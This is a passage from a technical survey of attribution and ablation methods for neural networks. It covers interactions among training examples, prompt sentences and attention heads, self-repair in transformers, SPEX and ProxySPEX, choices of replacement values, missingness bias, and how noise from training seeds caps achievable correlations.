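Every estimator so far, from COAR to AT2, predicts the effect of removing several units by adding up their scores. This fails when the units interact. Two units can be redundant, so that either is enough to produce the output, or synergistic, so that both are needed. One unit can also cancel part of another's effect, which is common inside language models. The table gives an invented example of each type.

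| | Either is enough | Both are needed | B cancels 70% of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both, A only, B only, neither | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out effects of A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.3 and −0.7 |
| Sum of leave-one-out effects | 0 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Regression scores at inclusion rate 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.37 and −0.63 |
| Sum of these scores | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.26 |
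| Regression scores at inclusion rate 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.65 and −0.35 |
| Sum of these scores | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| True effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

Leave-one-out scores sum to zero for the redundant pair and to twice the joint effect for the synergistic pair. At an inclusion rate of 0.5, the sums are exact only because there are two units. For the ten interchangeable copies in the earlier example, the scores at that rate sum to 0.02 instead of 1.

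### Copies in training data and prompts

The near-duplicate CIFAR-10 photographs and the 50 poisoned photographs described earlier are redundant in this sense. Someone who tested them by leave-one-out would conclude that none of them was responsible for the model's prediction.

Training examples can be redundant without being exact copies. In the sharp-threshold case that Saunshi and colleagues analyse, a network labels a test image correctly if more than half of a set of related photographs are in its training set. Suppose there are 21 such photographs. If one is removed from the full set, the label is still correct. When each photograph is included with probability 0.9, its regression score is the probability that exactly ten of the other 20 are present, which is 0.0000064. Ten of these scores add up to 0.000064. But deleting ten of the photographs from a random subset lowers the chance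 of a correct label by 0.69 on average, more than 10,000 times that sum, because the label is then correct only if all 11 of the others are present.

At an inclusion rate of 0.5, the sum is too large instead. Each score is 0.18, so ten of them add up to 1.8, but the average effect of deleting ten photographs is only 0.5.

Saunshi and colleagues also show that the effect of a group of $g$ units differs from the scaled sum of their scores by at most $(1-p)^{-g/2}\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the total squared weight of the pair and higher-order terms. This bound grows exponentially with the size of the group. However, they point out that in the removal experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the effect grew in proportion to the number of photographs or more slowly. Those experiments used margins instead of probabilities, which may be why the effect didn't grow exponentially.

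The same thing can happen in a prompt. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the probability of the model's answer is 0.99 with either or both sentences and 0.5 with neither. On ContextCite's log-odds scale, these are about 4.6 and 0. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, so a user might conclude that the model answered from memory. ContextCite gives each sentence about 2.3, which correctly flags both but wrongly predicts that deleting one would lower the answer's probability. Few studies seem to have measured this case directly, but it can't be rare, because more than a third of the items in the *One Fact, Many Places* test described earlier contained copies of the key fact.

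### Components that compensate for each other

Trained networks contain redundancy that nobody designed. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into logits. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the answer. If no other component changed, ablating it would lower the logit by that amount.

The logit usually falls by less. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect* for a language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples where they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer then added more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally push down the logit of the leading answer, pushed it down less. For layers in the middle of the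 network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. An earlier explanation was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

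In several families of models, many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of this compensation comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the running total and tends to amplify what remains after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as only a rough indication. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that counteract the head, and do so less once it is ablated.

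The best-documented case is a task in which GPT-2 small should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit of the right name normally exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57. Ablating all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowers the margin by a further 0.57.

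Leave-one-out therefore underrates both groups, because the backups compensate for missing name movers but do little while the name movers work. Regression on random ablations doesn't necessarily help. If each ablation disables a random 10% of the heads, all three name movers are missing in only one sample in a thousand, compared with one in eight if it disables half.

Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each candidate twice. For a known set of components $S$ and a candidate $u$, the quantity of interest is the change in the effect of $u$ once $S$ is gone:

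$$\big[F(N\setminus S)-F(N\setminus (S\cup\{u\}))\big]-\big[F(N)-F(N\setminus\{u\})\big].$$

This equals the sum of all interactions, of any order, that link $u$ to members of $S$, and it takes only two evaluations per candidate. Their version uses the logits of every possible next token and compares the sizes of the two changes. They tested it on the 141 heads other than the name movers. It ranked a documented backup above another head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single ablations and 0.67 for the best score computed from the intact model.

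The ranking depends on which heads are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the probability fell to 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a vision model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed rather than on how large a disturbance its removal caused.

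The method predicts repair less well outside the name task. Across four kinds of circuit, its rank correlation with independently measured repair was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

The same subtraction should work for a prompt. After deleting the highest-scoring sentence, one can recompute the leave-one-out effects of the others. If one of them is a copy of the deleted sentence, its effect would rise from zero to the full effect. This takes about a hundred more forward passes for a prompt of 98 sentences, but for training data it would take another training run for every photograph tested.

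### Backups or standing opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components don't switch on when another component fails, as the name suggests. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. The signal has its normal value at $\lambda=1$, a neutral value at 0, and the value it would have on the opposite statement at −1.

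If a unit switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines,

$$E(\lambda)=a+\gamma\lambda .$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. In 52 of these it was negative, so the unit contributed less to the verdict the stronger the signal was. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted values in between, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On this account, these units already counteract the signal before an ablation, and the ablation only reduces that opposition.

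The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and a straight-line fit over this range doesn't rule out other smooth curves. The linear law fits the GPT-2 case fairly well. The backup heads contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their response grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in that circuit, and seven followed the law, all with negative slopes.

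This kind of opposition also occurs in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern appeared only later in training. It was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the name movers' backups.

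Scores can fail to add up even when one head's response to another is steady and linear. In the last column of the table, B always subtracts 70% of whatever A supplies. Removing A also removes what B was responding to, so the output contains the product of "A is present" and "B is present". The set function therefore needs an interaction term whether the heads are backups or standing opponents.

Not every circuit has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit behind the concept of animacy in four models, searched again with the same method, and found almost nothing that could replace it. A backup spread thinly over many components is still possible. Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that some heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired. They expect self-repair to do limited harm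 to the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate leaves them near the top, though borderline components may be wrongly included or left out.

### Units that matter only together

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of synergy, a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment classifier rates the review as positive because of the combination "never fails". Methods that assign one score to each word score both "never" and "fails" as positive, which would lead a reader to think the model treats "fails" as praise.

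Synergy is common in questions whose answer requires facts from several documents. Suppose an answer needs five sentences and fails if any one is missing. Each sentence has a leave-one-out effect of 1, so the effects sum to 5, although deleting all five sentences changes the output by only 1. In ContextCite, a sentence affects the output only when the other four are present. This happens with probability 1/16 at its inclusion rate of 0.5, so each sentence scores 1/16 and the sum is about 0.31. Lower inclusion rates shrink the scores further. Because low rates are also the ones that reveal copies, no single rate is good for detecting both copies and synergy.

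It isn't clear whether redundancy or synergy is more common in real models. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes ablations of 20 pairs of internal features in a model of gene activity. Every joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, so none of the pairs was synergistic. But both features in each pair came from the same biological pathway, where redundancy is most likely.

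### SPEX: searching for the large terms

The general remedy is to add interaction terms to the surrogate. But a hundred units form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, so ordinary regression can't include them all.

SPEX relies on the observation that only a few of these terms are large. It uses the expansion at an inclusion rate of 0.5, rescaled so that each unit contributes a factor of +1 or −1. Its masks (patterns of kept and removed units) are designed so that the outputs can be combined into sums of many terms each. Because large terms are rare, many of these sums contain just one large term. The design also ensures that flipping chosen positions in the masks changes a term's sign according to which units it contains, so a series of flips gives a series of signs that identifies the term's group of units.

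Kang and colleagues take the flips from an error-correcting code, the kind used for noisy communication channels, so the algorithm can tolerate a few wrong signs. It decodes the terms that stand alone, subtracts them, and repeats the search on the rest.

SPEX can identify interactions in inputs with about 1,000 units, whereas earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20. On long inputs, it reproduced model outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each unit a single score. But it needs about 20,000 forward passes for an input of 100 units.

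### ProxySPEX: letting trees do the search

*ProxySPEX* replaces the designed masks with random ones and the decoding with a standard machine-learning model:

1. Draw random subsets, keeping each unit with probability 1/2, and record the output for each. The experiments use between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ subsets for $n$ units, which is roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 units.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to these outputs. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is unit 7 present?" and ends in a number. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the error that the earlier ones left.
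3. Convert the trees into a formula with interaction terms.
4. Keep only the largest terms, and if it improves accuracy on held-out data, re-estimate their coefficients by regression.

Step 3 is exact and needs no further runs of the large model. Suppose a tree splits on unit $i$, and the formulas for its two branches are $L$ and $R$. The formula for the whole tree is

$$\frac{L+R}{2}+s_i\,\frac{L-R}{2},$$

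where $s_i$ is +1 on the left branch and −1 on the right. Starting from the numbers at the ends of the branches and working upwards gives every term. A tree that asks at most three questions in a row can only produce terms with up to three units.

Trees find interactions one unit at a time. Once a tree has split on "never", later splits can capture a different effect of "fails" on each side, but the tree will split on "never" first only if that split improves the fit by itself. ProxySPEX therefore depends on a hierarchy among the terms, in which large terms for several units tend to come with large terms for smaller groups of the same units.

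The direct subset rate measures this. Dropping one unit at a time from a term gives a set of smaller groups, and the term's score is the share of those groups that are also among the $k$ largest terms. The rate is the average score of the $k$ largest terms. If the four largest terms are the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three score 1 (the constant by convention) and the last scores 1/2, because {1} is among the four and {3} is not. The rate is then 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

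On film reviews and captioned images, the rate stayed above 80% for every $k$ tried. The tests used 20 samples from each task and ran SPEX to find the terms, stopping once the fit had an $R^2$ above 0.9. Formulas with about 200 terms were as accurate as much longer ones. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the forward passes and was three to five times faster overall.

This evidence for hierarchy covers only parts of inputs and comes from two models, a small sentiment classifier and a model that matches images with captions. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for training examples or attention heads, where the method is also used. Some simple functions also violate the hierarchy. For example, at an inclusion rate of 0.5, the majority vote described earlier has a term for all three units together but none for any pair.

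### One algorithm on three kinds of unit

ProxySPEX is probably the clearest test of whether a method carries over, because the algorithm stays the same while the units change.

**Inputs.** Tests on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, with between 60 and 512 units per input, compared ProxySPEX with a LASSO fitted to the same masks. The LASSO gives each unit one score and is the same type of surrogate as ContextCite. ProxySPEX explained roughly 15 to 25% more of the variation in outputs. As the number of masks grew, the LASSO's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept rising, as one would expect if interactions make up what the LASSO fails to explain. Removing the units ProxySPEX chose also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO chose.

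**Training data.** ProxySPEX reused the 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on random halves of the dataset. It looked for interactions among training images for 60 test images. The images in the strongest redundant pairs look very similar to each other and to the test image. The strongest synergistic groups often seem to combine complementary features.

These are pictures, with no accuracy figures and no comparison with linear datamodels on unseen subsets. The search picks the largest interactions out of more than a billion possible pairs, and each training run adds noise, so some of the selected pairs could be there by chance. The paper also uses a rule of thumb to classify pairs as redundant or synergistic. One of its "synergistic" examples shows bird photographs that are in fact redundant, which the paper attributes to higher-order interactions.

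**Attention heads.** The third application was to find which heads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needs to answer multiple-choice questions about US history. ProxySPEX ran separately on layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, scoring the 96 heads in each group together. Each run used 5,000 random subsets and took about two and a half hours on one GPU. The output function was accuracy on 120 questions, so the scores describe a whole task instead of a single answer.

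The researchers then used the fitted surrogates to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. The heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with the LASSO in all three groups of layers and at all three levels of pruning. They also outperformed the best of 5,000 random selections. Each question accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences are weak evidence, but the consistent direction is encouraging.

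Interactions accounted for a larger share of the surrogate in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in one layer run in parallel, so none receives another's output. Their interactions must therefore come from later steps that combine their outputs, unlike the backup behavior in GPT-2.

The ablation method could also account for part of this. After setting some heads to zero, the researchers scaled up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate. Removing one head therefore changes the strength of the others, which creates an interaction within the layer even if the heads are otherwise unrelated. The scaling applied to all three groups, so it doesn't obviously explain the growth with depth, but repeating the experiment without scaling would show whether it does.

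The transfer is thus well supported for inputs and, on one task, for attention heads. For training data, the only evidence is that ProxySPEX runs and gives plausible examples. A direct test would be easy because the networks already exist. It would fit both surrogates to 250,000 of them and compare their predictions for the other 50,000.

### What interaction terms cost

The first drawback is the number of forward passes required. For a prompt of 98 sentences, the smallest setting in the ProxySPEX experiments takes about 1,300, while ContextCite gave useful scores for such a prompt with 32. The extra passes probably aren't worthwhile for a user who wants to know which two sentences an answer came from.

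Interactions also make the result harder to read. Individual scores can be sorted to find the most important units, but two hundred terms, many of them with overlapping groups and opposite signs, have no obvious order. Even choosing the ten units whose removal would matter most becomes an optimisation problem, which ProxySPEX solves with integer programming. Converting the terms back into a Shapley or Banzhaf value for each unit restores a simple list, but loses the information about interactions that the extra samples provided.

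Finally, the search can miss interactions and return nothing suspicious. In a simulation with ten random groups of five units and no terms for any smaller group, the boosted trees did poorly because no first split on a single unit improved their predictions. Accuracy on held-out subsets would reveal such a failure, but not which interactions the trees had missed. If a particular component or input is already suspected, such as a known circuit or a sentence with a high score, removing it and measuring the others again takes less computation and doesn't depend on a hierarchy.

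## What exactly is being removed, and from which model?

Interaction terms help a surrogate predict its set function, but the set function may still describe the wrong counterfactual. Suppose an image classifier outputs "crossword puzzle" whenever scattered patches of a photograph are blacked out. A surrogate could predict this perfectly on unseen masks, with an LDS of 1, but its scores would mostly reflect how the classifier responds to black squares rather than how it used the photograph.

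The risk that a removal creates an unrealistic model or input differs between training data, components and inputs. Retraining without a photograph gives a model that could have existed, since somebody might have collected the dataset without it. Zeroing a component gives a network that no training run produced, and its later layers receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training. Deleting a sentence from a prompt often leaves another ordinary prompt, but deleting single words or blacking out image patches usually leaves an unnatural input. The difficulty with training data is that training is random, so the same dataset can give many different models, and the analyst has to decide which of them the scores should describe.

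### What to put in place of a component

Shah and colleagues note, in a remark headed "Ablation is not removal", that setting weights or activations to zero systematically shifts the network's activations. COAR tries to predict the change in output that this shift causes. They also kept their ablations small so that the ablated networks would still resemble the originals. Zeroing 15% of the components considerably lowered the accuracy of both ResNets, but not that of the transformer.

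Zero is only one possible replacement for a component's output, and a different choice can change which component ranks first. In an invented example, a network's output is the sum of two heads. Head A outputs 9 or 11 equally often, and head B outputs −3 or 3 equally often. Setting A to zero changes the output by 10 on average, compared with 3 for B, so A ranks first. Setting each head to its own average (10 for A and 0 for B) changes the output by 1 for A and 3 for B, so B ranks first. Zeroing A mostly measures the loss of a constant that the rest of the network always receives. Zero is the right choice if the head will be deleted, and the average is better for finding which head carries information about the particular prompt.

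Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement value does damage. Deletion takes away information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or receive signals that contradict each other. Li and Janson want importance scores to measure deletion alone. Their method, optimal ablation, therefore uses the constant that disturbs the output least:

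$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\big[L\big(M(X;\,h=a),\,M(X)\big)\big].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $X$, $M(X;h=a)$ is the output with the component's activation $h$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ is a loss that measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than optimal ablation, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture's average loss can't be lower than that of its best constant. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that of optimal ablation is spoofing.

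They compared six replacements for the activations of attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using the name task described earlier. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which uses the activation from the same prompt with different names. This keeps most of the prompt intact, so it should cause little spoofing, but someone has to design a suitable partner for every prompt.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) |
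|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.59 | 11% |
| Mean | average over the task's prompts | 0.83 | 33% |
| Resampled | value from another random prompt | 0.83 | 18% |
| Counterfactual mean | average over prompts with changed names | 0.83 | 32% |
| Optimal | the constant $a^*$ | 0.91 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | value from the same prompt with changed names | 1 | 89% |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, almost nine tenths of what zero ablation measures for the median component is spoofing. The choice of replacement also changes which components appear to matter, since the ranking from zero ablation correlates at only 0.59 with the reference ranking. The reference is also a choice, so this correlation shows that the two rankings disagree, but not which is correct.

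Zeroing an irrelevant component also changes the running total that later layers read, which can disturb relevant components in those layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a pruned model must therefore keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

If a component outputs the same value on every prompt in the task, optimal ablation and mean ablation both replace it with that value and measure no effect, even if later layers depend on it completely. Optimal ablation would also be awkward to combine with regression, because the best constant for each component depends on which others are removed, so each group of components would need its own optimisation. COAR uses up to 200,000 random groups, far too many to optimise separately.

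On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Shah and colleagues tested halving the activations of the chosen filters instead of zeroing them. The average correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablation sizes between 1% and 40%, and scores fitted to halved filters also predicted the effects of zeroing them. This is a weak check, because halving moves an activation in the same direction as zeroing, but half as far. Refitting COAR with mean or resampled ablations would be a stronger check.

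### Black patches and missing words

A convolutional network can't process an image with a hole in it, so the analyst has to fill the gap. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. The predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, they bore little relation to its content. They changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, so lost information can't be the main cause. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

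A vision transformer treats image patches as separate tokens, so one can remove a patch by leaving out its token instead of painting over it. A small transformer tested this way mostly kept its original predictions, and when it changed them, the new class was usually related to the old one.

The bias also affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the top patches for two colours overlapped little more than random selections would. They then tested the explanations by blacking out the top patches, and blacking out randomly ranked patches changed the predictions about as fast as blacking out LIME's.

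Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and on original inputs. If $P'$ and $P$ are the two sets of class frequencies, the bias is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P'\,\|\,P)=\sum_c P'(c)\log\frac{P'(c)}{P(c)} .$$

With two classes and natural logarithms, if masking turns an even split into 80–20, the bias is 0.19. Sridhar and colleagues studied medical images, tables of medical data, and exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B with some words replaced by "UNKWORDS". Their brain-scan classifier drifted towards "healthy" as they masked more of the scan. A good classifier should drift somewhat, because a mask can cover the tumour, but the drift persisted when they left the central patches unmasked, where tumours were most likely to be.

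Fine-tuning on masked inputs reduced the bias to 0.0007 for brain scans, but it was still 0.17 and 0.15 on the two sets of exam questions. Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and apply a linear correction to its logits, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. This often reduced the bias at least as much as fine-tuning. But the target is questionable for attribution, because when removing a piece of the input should change the answer, the correction is fitted to undo that change and may shrink real effects along with the bias.

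In text, words can be deleted or replaced with a marker, and the choice can affect how faithful an attribution method appears. *ICE* (2026) tested how faithful attention and gradient scores were to GPT-2's sentiment predictions, using 100 examples. When the test deleted words, attention scores had a win rate of 59.8% and gradient scores 52.8%. When it replaced them with an "unknown" marker, the rates fell to 12.9% and 22.0%, reversing the order of the two methods. Attention's lead under deletion is small enough to be chance, but the drop in both rates is too large for that. *ICE* attributes the drop to degenerate outputs from masking.

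By contrast, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends a mask marker on the grounds that, unlike zeros and averages, it doesn't add artificial signals. The disagreement probably stems from differences in training. The marker appears constantly in the training of models that fill in masked words, whereas GPT-2 was trained on ordinary text without one.

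Deletion causes problems too. According to *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025), dropping words breaks the grammar and can make generated text erratic. One variant of the paper's method therefore substitutes neutral words chosen by another language model. But these words are still new content, so they can cause spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

Deleting a word also moves every later token to a new position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by leaving the text in place and blocking attention to the selected tokens. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) allows partial blocking by giving each token a weight between 0 and 1 in the attention mask. This defines what it means to remove 30% of a word, which derivative-based methods need. A model that has never run with partly blocked tokens may still respond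 to them oddly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid much of this by deleting whole sentences, and mention placeholders only as an alternative. The remaining text is usually grammatical, although an "it" may lose the noun it referred to. Broken grammar may be another reason ContextCite was less accurate when its units were single words.

### The ceiling from training randomness

Retraining needs no replacement values, but its results are noisy. A surrogate's expected squared error on a single run is its squared error in predicting $\bar F(K)$, the average output over many runs on subset $K$, plus the variance of the training noise. *MAGIC* calls these the reducible and the irreducible error.

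The irreducible error also limits the correlation that any method can reach. Suppose the test averages $R$ runs per subset and compares these averages $\bar y_R$ with the predictions $\hat F(K)$. The seeds are independent of the predictions, so noise leaves the covariance unchanged. But it does add to the variance of the outputs:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat F,\bar y_R)=\mathrm{Cov}(\hat F,\bar F),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar y_R)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

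Here $\sigma_F^2$ is the signal variance, meaning the variance of $\bar F$ across subsets, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance across seeds. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat F,\bar y_R)=\frac{\mathrm{corr}(\hat F,\bar F)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

With a signal variance of 1, a seed variance of 3 and one run per subset, the ceiling is $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$, the score of a method that predicts every average exactly. For rank correlation, the ceiling is about 0.48 if predictions and outputs are jointly normal.

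In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trace this formula to Spearman's 1904 work. They measured $\lambda$ by retraining 20 or 40 times on each of several hundred random halves of three datasets. The ceilings in the table follow from their median ratios.

| Training data and model | Noise ratio $\lambda$ | Ceiling, 1 run | Ceiling, 5 runs | Ceiling, 20 runs |
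|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 from scratch | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI (questions and sentences), fine-tuned BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The two language models started from the same pretrained parameters in every run, which may be why their outputs varied less. A correlation of 0.4 with single runs would be close to the best possible on CIFAR-10 but poor on QNLI. If the networks of Ilyas and colleagues were about as noisy as the CIFAR-10 networks here, the highest possible rank correlation with single runs was around 0.46, and their datamodels' 0.320 was about 70% of that.

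With at least two runs per subset, one can also correct for the noise. The differences between runs on the same subset give an estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Subtracting $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the variance of the averaged outputs gives an estimate of the signal variance, which one can use to recompute the correlation. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two runs per subset removed much of the bias that remained after plain averaging over 20 runs. The correction gives a fairer estimate of how well a method predicts the average model, but it doesn't improve predictions of a particular model.

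### Fixing the seed

Noise is a much bigger problem when less data is removed. If the effects of photographs are additive, the signal variance is about 25 times smaller when random subsets omit 1% of the data than when they omit half, while training noise stays about the same. For CIFAR-10, the ratio of noise to signal variance would then rise from 3.43 to about 87, and the ceiling for single runs would fall to 0.11.

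The single-model setting, which *MAGIC* introduced, fixes every random choice in training, so the irreducible error is zero. Removing an example is defined as multiplying its loss by zero, which keeps all the other examples in their places in the training order. Deleting the example and reshuffling the rest could produce a different order and a different model, even with the same seed.

Fixing the seed lets us study how an example affected the specific model that was deployed. We can't learn this from an average over models trained with different seeds. But studying one model doesn't show whether the effect would appear in another run.

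The one-parameter example used earlier to explain derivatives through training shows how different two runs can be. Training took one step on an example with target 2 and then one on an example with target 4, and their scores were 0.5 and 1.5. In the opposite order, the final parameter is

$$\theta=2u_2+0.5\,u_1(2-2u_2)=u_1+2u_2-u_1u_2 ,$$

where $u_1$ still belongs to the example with target 2. The scores are now 0 and 1. The first example has no effect because the parameter has already reached 2 when training gets to it. Both sets of scores are exact for their own run, and neither shows what training on these two examples does in general.

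*f-INE* (2025) reports a similar result for influence functions, TRAK and TracIn. One training example scored high when it came early in the data order and much lower when it came later.

Averaging the scores over seeds answers the more general question about the learning algorithm. In the toy example, the averages over the two orders are 0.25 and 1.25. *MAGIC* notes that averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds gives perfect predictions for the learning algorithm, but average predictions don't show how any one model would behave. Averaging also takes more compute, because each additional seed needs its own derivatives for every test example.

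Even the average prediction across training runs may miss an example's effect on how much predictions vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) predicts how the whole distribution of outputs across runs changes when an example is removed. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A score based on averages would rank the neighbour low, even though removing it makes any single run much less reliable.

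Removing a component or part of a prompt requires no retraining, but an analyst may still end up explaining a different model from the one in question. Closed models often expose too little for attribution, so people study an open model instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compared models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the median $r^2$ was 0.67 for predictions but only 0.40 for the effects of deleting single sentences. Models that agree on the answer can thus depend on different parts of the passage. AttriBoT found a correlation of 0.94 between two Llama models, equivalent to an $r^2$ of 0.88, but one shouldn't expect a correlation that high between unrelated models.

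### A fixed response doesn't show what the model would have written

The output function can introduce a mismatch even when the removal is sound. ContextCite, like many methods for generated text, scores the probability of the original response after each deletion. Suppose the response is "The bridge opened in 1932", and deleting a sentence lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.1. The model might now write "It opened in 1932", "The bridge opened in 1935" or "The text doesn't give a date". The score is the same in all three cases, even though the answer hasn't changed in the first.

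Long responses pose a further problem because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. If a response gives a date in its first sentence and repeats it in the third, the first mention is still there when the analyst scores the third sentence. Deleting the source of the date from the prompt will therefore barely lower the probability of the repetition, and an attribution for the third sentence alone could miss the passage the date came from.

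When the output function is the loss on a fixed text, a higher loss after retraining without some of the data, or after removing a component, shows that the text has become less likely, but not what the changed model would write instead. With a ten-class classifier, one can record the logits of all the classes after each removal and see which is highest, but there are far too many possible responses to do this for text.

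An alternative is to let the model write a new response after every removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this when they prune a prompt, but not when they compute scores. Comparing new responses requires a measure of how much the meaning has changed, and sampling them adds randomness. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but one early change can then alter everything after it, which is hard for a linear surrogate to fit. A reasonable compromise would be to compute scores with the fixed response, then generate new responses for the few removals that seem to matter most.

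### Which remedies carry over

Averaging over randomness applies to all three kinds of unit. Resampled ablations and methods that fill a masked patch with plausible content draw their replacements at random, so their outputs are noisy, just as a training run's are. The ceiling formula holds for them too, with draws in place of seeds. Running every subset with two independent draws would show how much of COAR's or LIME's apparent error is noise from the replacements. Newly generated responses could be treated the same way.

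The same ways of choosing a replacement value can be used for components and inputs. Mean ablation of a component corresponds to filling an image patch with the average colour. Li and Janson's definition of optimal ablation also covers a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. One could therefore learn a neutral replacement for words instead of choosing a marker by hand.

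Another possible remedy is to train on inputs with missing pieces. Jain and colleagues greatly reduced the bias in ResNets by removing half of the patches at random during training. Dropout is the counterpart for components. Either method produces scores that describe the newly trained model, so it is of little use to someone who needs to explain an existing one.

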